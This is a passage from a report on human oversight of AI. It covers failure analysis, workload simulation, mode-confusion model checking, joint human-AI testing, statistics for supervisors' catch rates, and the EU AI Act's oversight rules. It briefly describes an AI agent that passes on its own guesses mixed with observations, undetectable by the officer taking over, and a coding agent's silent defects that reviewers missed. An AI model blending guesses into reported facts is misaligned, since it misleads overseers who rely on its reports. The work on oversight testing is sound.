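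After finding an insufficiency, the manufacturer can improve the system or restrict where it operates, and has to keep monitoring it in use. Thinking of the triggering conditions is the hard part. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to write unusual scenarios, such as narrow or cluttered passages, and runs them in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the autonomous system violates a safety constraint during the run. The paper calls the weakness this exposes a "functional gap", but its test covers only the autonomous system, so someone still has to work out whether a supervisor would step in.

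*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* is about AI that detects cars from laser scans. The analyst has to establish under which conditions the detector meets its target, and an average detection rate doesn't show this. The warehouse also relied on an overall figure when it accepted one rating for both cardboard and plastic wrap.

### Simulating the work of monitoring

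Unlike the analysis above, a simulation can show how busy the supervisor will be from one minute to the next. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with one agent for each flight crew and one for the air traffic controller.

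They sorted the work into eight groups, such as speed control and dealing with unusual situations. They then tried five ways of dividing the authority to do it, ranging from the controller doing everything to the crews doing everything. They divided responsibility in the same five ways, which gave 25 combinations. Authority and responsibility matched in five of these. The other 20 contained mismatches, and for each mismatch the software automatically gave the responsible agent a monitoring task.

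As the crews gained authority, the controller had fewer tasks to carry out. But total demand, including monitoring, depended more on who was responsible than on who did the work. If the crew controls an aircraft's speed but the controller is still responsible for it, the controller has to monitor the speed instead of setting it.

In one combination, the controller's workload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and there were three bursts of heavy monitoring. When the work was shared evenly, the agents needed more information from each other to do their own tasks.

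The simulation estimates how much monitoring a given arrangement requires, and when. It can't show that mismatches lead people to monitor, because the researchers programmed that rule into it.

Its agents were also designed to act at once and never make a mistake, so any problem had to come from the arrangement itself. This makes a bad result more informative than a good one. Designers can immediately reject an arrangement that overloads a perfect controller, but one that doesn't may still fail with real people, because a controller might miss things and crews would make errors that need correcting.

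As a rough calculation for the warehouse, suppose each of the six robots needs 40 seconds of the supervisor's attention every five minutes. The supervisor is then busy for 240 of every 300 seconds, or 80% of the time, before looking for any problem that a robot did not report. Requests will often overlap, and when they do, the second robot will have to wait.

Simulations can also include imperfect people. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* reports an earlier NASA-funded project that used the same modelling approach for a single cockpit. The project varied how the pilot managed the work, how many tasks the pilot could handle, the automation, and the flight scenario, for 144 combinations.

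### When the operator is wrong about the mode

Some false beliefs come from automation that changes its own behavior. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds, so the same button can do different things in different modes. Eric Johnson's report gives the example of the VNAV (vertical navigation) button in a cockpit. The aircraft's response when the pilot presses it depends on factors that include the aircraft's position relative to its planned path and the altitude air traffic control has cleared.

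Analysts can use model checking to search for situations in which the operator is mistaken about the machine's current mode. The analyst writes two small models, one of the machine's modes and one of the operator's beliefs about them, and lists the events that change each. Software then checks every possible sequence of events and reports any that ends in a mismatch between the two models.

Suppose a warehouse robot can be either moving or paused. When the supervisor presses "pause", the robot stops and the supervisor believes it has stopped, so the two models agree. But the designers have added a time limit that nobody told the supervisor about. After 60 seconds with a clear path, the robot sets off again and could hurt a worker restacking the load. The software would report a sequence of two events, pressing "pause" and waiting 60 seconds, after which the robot is moving and the supervisor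 thinks it is paused.

A careful designer would spot this without software in a system with two modes, but autopilots have far more modes, and these interact. In 2002 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, published a model check of the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, based on an incident that NASA researchers had observed in a flight simulator. The crew had set the autopilot to climb and then level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to its levelling-off mode, which also cleared the setting that had armed that mode. A moment later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with nothing armed to stop the climb, and the aircraft went through 5,000 feet.

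Rushby modelled the autopilot and gave the pilot a simple belief that an autopilot armed to level off will do so. The software found a sequence of events that led to the mismatch. Because Rushby already knew about the incident, this shows that the method can find such a problem, but not that it would have found this one in advance. The method is useful in practice because designers can change the autopilot's logic and run the search again to see whether any mismatch remains.

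Model checking can also follow STPA. In a thesis on software safety, Abdulkhaleq turns the constraints from STPA into logical formulas and uses them to verify software and generate test cases. For the warehouse, one formula might state that a robot never moves until the supervisor has ended the pause.

The search is exhaustive only for the models the analyst wrote. Real supervisors don't all believe the same thing, and an analyst who leaves the time limit out of the robot's model will find no mismatch. Learned components add another difficulty. A model checker can cover the modes of the software around a neural network, but checking modes can't show whether the network recognises a shifted load under plastic wrap.

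### Varying the estimate of the AI

All these methods depend on the analyst's estimate of what the AI can do. In the warehouse table, that estimate is the robot's rating. In STPA it affects which scenarios get attention, and under ISO 21448 it affects which triggering conditions analysts think to look for. The air traffic simulation assumed the AI was perfect. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review written with new nuclear power plants in mind, found that many of the methods since 1983 for dividing work between people and machines are qualitative and descriptive. The estimate may therefore be only an expert's opinion, and a second expert who has read the same marketing material will probably share it.

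The simplest precaution is to lower each of the AI's ratings in turn and check which rows are no longer covered. In the warehouse, this would have identified two rows, stopping for people and noticing a shifted load, before anyone knew about the plastic wrap.

Designers can then put numbers on those rows. Suppose the warehouse moves 1,000 pallets a day and 10 of the loads shift. The robot notices a share r of these, and the supervisor catches a share d of the ones the robot misses. The number that nobody notices each day is

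10 × (1 − r) × (1 − d).

The warehouse has decided to tolerate one unnoticed shifted load every ten days. These are the expected numbers over ten days:

| Share the robot notices | No view of the load (d = 0) | Supervisor catches 40% | Supervisor catches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 97% | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 2 |

The original design meets the target only if the robot detects at least 99% of shifted loads. Adding a camera and a supervisor who catches 40% of the misses lowers that requirement only to 98.3%. If plastic wrap has reduced the robot's detection rate to 80%, the supervisor would have to catch 95% of the misses. The programmers who reviewed a coding agent's work fixed only 39% of its silent defects. That was a different task, but the result should make a designer wary of counting on 95%.

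Working out such a threshold is often more useful than measuring the AI's exact ability, because the designer then only needs to know whether the AI is safely above it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a rule for how much testing that takes. If an AI makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A manufacturer whose robot noticed all of 100 shifted loads has therefore shown that it notices at least about 97%, which is not enough here. Supporting 99% would take 300 loads without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to loads like those in the test, so a test on 300 cardboard boxes would not show how well the robot notices shifted loads in plastic wrap.

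A designer might add a second AI to check the load instead of relying on the supervisor. This helps less if both AIs tend to miss the same loads, which is a concern for language models at least. Tan cites a study in which Kim and colleagues found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 models. Larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

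Tan also suggests deciding beforehand what will happen if the evidence falls short. He divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work and recorded for each one whether AI would take part, what evidence its output needed and, where applicable, what the fallback was. The AI wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and this passed all 23 automatic checks. Some of the later stress results also looked favorable, but they didn't count as a pass because there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so the decision went to an engineer. This was a single demonstration that Tan ran of his own framework, and he does not claim that it made the workflow safer or faster.

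The warehouse could adopt a similar rule. Until the robot has passed a large enough test with plastic-wrapped loads, its rating for them stays at "unreliable", and a worker checks each of those pallets before it moves and again at set points along the route. The supervisor's catch rate also needs evidence, which has to come from watching supervisors at work.

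## Testing people and AI together before deployment

By the designers' figures, the warehouse's supervisors may have to catch 95% of the shifted loads that the robot misses. To find out whether they can, the company needs a joint test, which measures how people and AI perform together, including when the AI is wrong. Most tests of AI leave people out. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for concentrating on what AI can do on its own.

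### Why separate scores do not predict the pair

The company could test the robot and the supervisor separately on the same loads and see where their mistakes overlap. That would be better than comparing their averages, but people behave differently once they see an AI's answer, as the readers in Yan Chen's mammogram study did.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how well the separate scores of people and a language model predict their joint score. For each of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, they recorded how often people answered correctly alone, how often the model did, and how often people did after chatting with the model. Predictions based on the two separate scores correlated with the actual joint scores at 0.55 to 0.63, so they explained only about 30% to 40% of the variation between questions.

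Only a few people answered each question with each model, so random noise accounts for some of the rest, but probably not most of it. Chang and colleagues calculated that if people with AI had matched the AI's own accuracy on each question, the two sets of scores would have correlated at about 0.9. The actual correlation was about 0.45.

A buyer who compares models by how they score alone can also overpay. GPT-4o beat a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, by 25 percentage points when each worked alone. When people used them, the lead shrank to between 5 and 9 points. Both models are old now, so the exact figures matter less than the loss of most of the lead.

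A model can perform much better alone than when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Three language models, given the full text of a scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search.

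The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information. Users also often failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions. A test that pastes the whole scenario into the model would miss both of these user problems, because nobody has to describe the symptoms or choose among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the people with users simulated by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted the real users' results, so testing with them would have been misleading too.

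A result from testing people and AI together in one setting may not apply in another. SERC (2025), a US systems engineering research centre, simulated different ways of combining people and AI to deal with improvised explosive devices. The combinations' results did not fall between those of the cases the researchers had expected to be best and worst. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of devices the same greatly changed how some combinations compared with others.

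### An assumption that militaries seldom test

Armed forces have a particular reason to test people and AI together, since many of them promise that a person will remain in control of AI. At a 2024 conference in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues argued in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems depend on a person stepping in to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively. Testers also tend to ignore the possibility that the person will overrule the machine when it is correct.

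An AI that is 95% reliable but whose errors people struggle to fix may do worse in practice than a 90% reliable AI that works better with its operators. Suppose operators catch 20% of the first AI's errors and 70% of the second's. The first then leaves 4% of cases wrong and the second 3%. A procurement office that tested the AIs without their operators would buy the first, even though it leaves more cases wrong in use.

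In a 2021 briefing, IDA, a US defence research institute, wrote that human-machine teams had never been tested and evaluated. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. One is that a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues assess ways to support the other seven but not this one, partly because testing it requires experiments with people, which their collection of practices did not cover.

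None of this shows how often militaries run such tests, because many results are secret and Richard and colleagues chose which documents to review. But a promise of human oversight needs evidence, and outsiders cannot assume that the evidence exists. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

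Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for a test. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reassigns military tasks faster than officers can examine the changes. Officers will approve more of its proposals as it becomes more reliable, but also as approving becomes a habit, so a 99% approval rate could have either cause. To tell the two apart, testers have to include some proposals that officers should reject.

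### Joint Activity Testing

One established method does this. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, the same Woods who described the responsibility/authority double-bind, belong to a laboratory at Ohio State University that has developed Joint Activity Testing since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how the whole human-machine system performs as the challenge to it increases. In outline, it works like this:

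1. The testers choose cases that range from easy to hard and measure how challenging each one is. The challenge can come from the AI, for instance when its advice is badly wrong.
2. People work through the cases with the AI and without it. They may also try several versions of the AI.
3. The testers plot performance against challenge, with a line for each arrangement. Ohio State's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the result a Joint Performance Graph.
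4. They look at how the lines slope. If performance falls gently as cases get harder, the pair is coping. If it collapses, the system is brittle.
5. The organisation decides whether to accept the AI, reject it or pay for a redesign.

The slopes are also supposed to help testers anticipate cases they did not try. This is useful when the worst cases are too rare or dangerous to stage. But it assumes that the trend continues, and a system that fails suddenly may show no warning signs beforehand.

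Morey, Rayo and Woods published their largest study in June 2025. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

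Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The study added four kinds of AI support:

- none
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations on the patient's data, marking what was relevant
- both the prediction and the annotations

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants' judgments were 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

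A judgment that is 120% worse sounds impossible, so it helps to know what the percentages measure. They compare the change in participants' concern with how well participants separated emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, a separation of 3 points. These ratings are invented, but they show how the scale works:

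| Effect of the AI on an emergency patient's rating | Change in points | New rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% better | +1.8 | 8.8 |
| 100% worse | −3 | 4 |
| 120% worse | −3.6 | 3.4 |

At 100% worse, nurses are no more concerned about the emergency patient than about a typical stable one, and at 120% worse they are less concerned. The percentages are not error rates, and they can't show how many emergencies a nurse would have missed, because that depends on the rating at which the nurse would act. A nurse who calls a doctor at a rating of 5 or higher would still call if the AI lowered the rating from 9 to 6, but not if it lowered it from 7 to 4.

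These results also cover the AI at its best and worst, and an average would have hidden the worst. For a rough estimate, suppose each prediction either improves judgment by 60% or worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The average effect then stays positive until about 36% of predictions are misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might therefore approve an AI whose predictions misled nurses about one patient in three.

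Misleading AI predictions led participants to misjudge cases that they otherwise found easy but the AI did poorly on. Their separate scores would have looked reassuring, because neither the participants nor the AI were better on every case and each might have been expected to make up for the other's mistakes. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, which the researchers do not attribute to laziness.

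The study had 462 participants, far more than the 20 to 30 in the laboratory's usual projects. But only 12 were qualified nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. The large number of participants also doesn't make up for having only ten patients. Few of the ten can have had the most misleading predictions, and other patients might have produced quite different percentages. Participants also couldn't observe the patients in person. A nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe has better evidence against a low-risk prediction than a student looking at a chart.

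Morey, Rayo and Woods write that every AI they have tested this way looked impressive on its own and that each test revealed significant vulnerabilities. This record doesn't show how common such vulnerabilities are, because the three researchers developed the method and want others to use it, and organisations may ask them to test the systems they are worried about. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are slow and expensive and need expert planning.

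### Designing a test for the warehouse

The warehouse's managers have given supervisors a camera that shows the load, and want to know whether the supervisors will notice when a load has shifted and the robot has not detected it. The managers can start by running the robot with plastic-wrapped pallets and keeping recordings of the shifts it misses. Real failures are better for this test than invented ones because testers tend to invent failures that look obvious.

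In normal work, the robot would miss only about 2 shifted loads in 1,000 pallets. A test with that mix would be almost all waiting, so the testers include more failures. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) calls for testing AI on random samples from a precisely defined area of use, but allows testers to draw more samples from critical regions if they adjust the results. Here, the company adjusts by taking the robot's miss rate from a random sample of pallets and using the joint test only for the supervisor's catch rate.

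Many of the failures have to be silent, meaning that the robot reports "load secure" when the load has slipped. If the robot raised an alarm every time, the company would learn only how well supervisors respond to alarms. The test also needs plenty of loads that the robot judges correctly and some false alarms, because a supervisor who stopped every robot would catch every fault but also halt the warehouse. Using recorded video or a closed-off aisle ensures that a missed fault doesn't injure anyone.

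Supervisors should first work with the robot long enough to form habits. In the simulated cockpit, people with consistently reliable automation began to miss more failures after about 20 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed the problem. The test must also match the rest of the job. These supervisors watch six robots and spend much of their time answering requests, so testing them with one robot would overstate their performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recounts how an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

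Small features of the screen can also matter. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It lists the timing, size, shape and number of the marks among the factors that may affect how well people read the images. A test result for one version of the warehouse's display may therefore not hold after a redesign.

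To find out why supervisors miss a fault, testers can record each supervisor's judgment of the camera image before and after the robot's message appears. A supervisor who spots the slipped load but changes their mind after reading the message trusts the robot too much. One who never spots it may need a better camera angle or more time. Answering first may change how people use the advice, so Chang and colleagues had some participants answer first and let others see the AI's advice straight away. The warehouse could divide its supervisors the same way. It could also tell supervisors in a few trials that the load may have shifted. If they still can't see it, the camera is inadequate and greater vigilance won't help.

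Finally, testers need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. A single score combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and it depends on how many cases of each kind the testers chose to include.

### Two ways to pass

Before running the test, the organisation has to decide what counts as a pass. It could require the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone, which would justify paying the person. Or it could require them to do no worse than the unaided person, which would justify buying the AI. Consider invented results for a hospital AI that classifies 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent:

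| Correct decisions | AI right (900 patients) | AI wrong (100 patients) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Person with AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |

Together, the person and the AI do much better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. The person still catches 40 errors among the 100 patients whom the AI misjudges, and the hospital would miss those errors if a manager removed the person because of the overall scores. Working alone, the person would have judged 80 of those 100 patients correctly, so working with the AI halved the number they got right.

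The best arrangement depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Suppose the 100 patients are mostly emergencies, and a mistake about one of them does ten times as much harm as a mistake about any other patient. The total harm is then 380 units for the person alone, 645 for the pair and 1,000 for the AI alone, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. With these numbers, the pair is best only if a mistake about one of the 100 does between about 1.1 and 3.4 times as much harm as a mistake about any other patient.

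Testers could expose this loss by applying the unaided-person criterion separately to cases where the AI is wrong. But almost every useful AI would fail if this were an absolute rule, because anyone who takes its good advice will sometimes take its bad advice. A hospital could instead decide in advance the maximum loss it will accept on those cases, based on the harm the loss would cause.

Most published experiments compare people using AI with people working alone, but don't test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever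 of the two was better alone. Results varied widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the pattern matches their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which covered almost entirely different studies. A vendor's claim that its AI improves people's work can therefore be true even when the AI would have done better without them.

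Neither criterion guarantees that the system is safe enough. A person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone and still miss too many shifted loads, so the warehouse also needs a minimum catch rate.

### How many trials a catch rate needs

The rule that set the size of the robot's test applies to supervisors too. Suppose they in fact catch only 90% of silent faults. The probability that they catch all of n independent faults is 0.9^n, which falls below 5% at n = 29. If they catch 29 out of 29, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 90%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, which also shows how many trials the company needs if it allows one miss:

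| Catch rate to support | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The warehouse needs its supervisors to catch 95% of faults, so to pass the test they would have to catch 59 in a row. Even supervisors who really catch 99% of faults would fail about 45% of the time. A company that fails may be tempted to repeat the test until it passes. With five attempts, supervisors who catch exactly 95% would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once, instead of 5% with one attempt. The company therefore has to set the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them.

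Showing that supervisors fall short is much easier. If they catch 12 of 30 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 23% to 59%. The company then knows that it cannot rely on these supervisors to catch 95% of faults, and can spend money on a better sensor.

All these figures assume independent trials, and repeated trials on one person aren't independent because they mostly measure that person. Suppose nine supervisors in ten catch every fault and the tenth catches none, for an overall catch rate of 90%. A company that tests one randomly chosen supervisor 29 times has a 90% chance of seeing a perfect score, compared with under 5% if it tests 29 supervisors once each.

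Real supervisors differ less sharply, and statisticians use a correction for such cases. They divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials each person completes and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. Ten supervisors who complete 30 trials each provide 300 trials, which would be enough to support a catch rate of 99% if they were independent. With ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 44 independent trials, which support a catch rate of 90%. More trials with the same ten people could never raise that equivalent number above 50. The correction is approximate when nobody misses anything, but it shows why the company should recruit more people before adding more trials.

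If 59 supervisors all watch one recording of a pallet tipping to the left, the company has tested only one fault. In medicine, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, people reading medical images disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, so health authorities often expect studies in which several readers all assess the same large set of cases.

Helmer and colleagues say that tests of most military systems can get tens of participants at best. That is enough to support a claim that people catch 90% of a system's errors, or perhaps 95%, but not 99%. If a system is safe only when people catch 99% of its errors, its designers can rarely prove it is safe, and they would do better to change the design so that it relies less on the supervisor.

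### Estimating errors that nobody found

Testers know which faults they planted, but the AI will also make its own errors during a trial. Two people who review the same output independently can help estimate how many it made.

Suppose an AI has drafted a long technical manual. One reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 50 different errors. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all errors, then 40 is two-thirds of the total, so the manual contains about 60 errors and 10 remain unseen. The general formula is

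total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about ten errors in either direction. More seriously, the formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer found it. In practice, both reviewers find the easy errors and both miss the hard ones. Suppose the manual also omits 40 safety warnings, and neither reviewer thought to look for omissions. The reviewers' counts and the estimate of 60 would stay the same, but the true number of errors would be 100, and 50 would remain instead of 10.

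Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, so it is safest to treat it as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one checks the numbers and the other checks the wording, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate the total. Reviewers with different training but the same instructions are probably the best compromise. Using the AI as the second reviewer is risky because it may well miss the same things it missed when writing the manual.

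Testers can check the estimate by planting errors. Suppose the estimated total of 60 implies that the reviewers together find 83% of the real errors. If they find only half of the planted omissions, the testers know that the reviewers share a blind spot for omissions.

### Vigilance, fading skill and updates

As in the laboratory experiments, frequent planted faults can raise the catch rate above what the company can expect in normal work. The Digital Medicine Society similarly warns that including unusually many difficult cases in a medical test is useful for stress testing but can bias the results.

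The warehouse can reduce this problem by giving each supervisor only one fault. For example, each could watch 499 ordinary loads at 30 seconds each, with one silent fault near the end. That takes about four hours and matches the expected rate of 2 errors in 1,000 loads. It also makes the trials more independent, since each comes from a different person with no practice. But showing a catch rate of 95% would then require 59 supervisors, more than most warehouses employ. A more practical option is to show some supervisors a fault every 20 loads and others one every 200. If the second group catches noticeably fewer, the company knows that the first group's result is too optimistic and that the catch rate in daily work could be lower than both.

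Four hours is still too short for skills to fade. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments they collected don't show how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. The company can repeat the test after six months and include a session in which the supervisors judge loads without the robot's messages. If their unaided performance has dropped, they need regular practice, and the original catch rate no longer applies.

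The AI will also change in the meantime. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can change through its prompts, tools, rules or memory while the underlying model stays the same. In one of their scenarios, an AI maintains a picture of a military situation from one shift to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with the observations, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. Nobody has installed a new version, so nothing prompts a new test, and the old results gradually stop applying to the system.

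They recommend setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for it. For the warehouse, those conditions might include a software update, a new type of packaging or the replacement of several supervisors. After an update, the company could first test the robot alone, which is cheap. If the robot now misses different kinds of shift, even if it misses fewer overall, the supervisors need a new joint test with it because they may be worse at spotting the new kinds.

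A manufacturer can also respond to a failed test by fixing the particular faults the testers used. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against relying on such patches, because no test covers every way a system can fail and a patch can introduce new problems. They would rather help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. To measure how well people do this, each new test needs some faults that neither the manufacturer nor the supervisors have seen.

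## What laws and standards require developers to show

Few rules require companies to test people and AI together. Some require only that a person be involved, others require that the person have suitable tools and training, and a few require measured results. Of these, measured results are the most likely to reveal a functional gap that the designer doesn't suspect.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect someone if they are based solely on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each automated credit score. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who rarely disagrees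 with the score, but it doesn't require the lender to measure how often that person catches a wrong one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as many hiring tools and medical devices. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The table applies the European Commission's *Article 14* to the hospital alarm filter, assuming the filter counts as high-risk.

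| Paragraph | What it requires | On the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A design that people can effectively oversee | Some way to notice wrongly suppressed alarms |
| 2 | Oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks, including under foreseeable misuse | Allowing for nurses who skip a round because no alarm has sounded |
| 3 | Measures that fit the risk, autonomy and context, either built in or left to the deployer | A log of suppressed alarms, or regular bedside checks |
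| 4(a) | Overseers able to understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the filter is weak on breathing, and seeing what it suppresses |
| 4(b) | Overseers able to remain aware of automation bias | Training or reminders |
| 4(c) | Overseers able to interpret the output correctly | Knowing that silence doesn't mean the patient is well |
| 4(d) | Overseers able to disregard or override the output | Restoring all alarms for one patient |
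| 4(e) | Overseers able to stop the system safely | Switching the filter off |

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except for uses in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people find the same wrong match convincing.

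The provider has to enable people to do the things listed in paragraph 4, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't explicitly have to show that they succeed. The Act's documentation rules require an assessment of the oversight measures, which a provider could write without testing any nurses. A regulator could interpret the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 as requiring more, particularly since Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't mention trials in which people are shown wrong output.

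Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14's reference to automation bias makes it the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer and partly depends on how the deployer organises the work. A filter's maker can put a warning on the screen but can't give the nurses more time. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention the bias.

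Awareness is also a weak remedy. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors who received wrong advice did worse despite their AI training.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision was. This is a serious problem for a regulator reviewing individual decisions about, say, job applicants. A joint test largely avoids it, because the testers choose cases whose answers they know. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias, which could be a way to introduce joint tests.

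### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not apply yet. Its general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and asylum
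- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices

Systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030.

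Article 14 does not apply directly to some products in this report. The omnibus moved machinery, which would include the warehouse robot, to a list of products that have their own rules. Cars are also on that list. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The omnibus also weakened a general training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

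How much proof Article 14 requires in practice will depend heavily on a technical standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the areas for which it has requested standards. Companies that follow a standard with the right legal status are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The German standards body DIN has published a draft of the European oversight standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. If a written description of oversight is enough to meet the final version, few providers will have a reason to do more.

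### Green's objection and the replies

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people often can't do. Such a policy therefore prevents little harm, but it makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt because officials can point to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, that person is also likely to take the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

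Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic review approved its case. Under the policies he criticised, an agency could usually adopt the algorithm first and leave others to discover that oversight was failing.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which operators did identify automated errors, and calls the overall results mixed. It also describes a design in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which has improved accuracy on some tasks. The design still leaves a gap, because nobody checks the single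 answers and a person can't choose a right answer that isn't in the set. But the designer knows roughly how often the set will omit the right answer, provided that the cases in use resemble those used to set the 95%.

Sterz and colleagues also set out four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. The ward's nurses lack enough knowledge, and the drunk driver in Philadelphia had impaired self-control. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders also fails the self-control condition, so this condition applies to the design of the job as well as to the worker.

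These conditions are a useful checklist but can't replace a test. The programmers who reviewed a coding agent's work seemed to meet all four, yet they missed most of the silent defects. One could say they didn't know where to look, but this was discovered only by planting defects.

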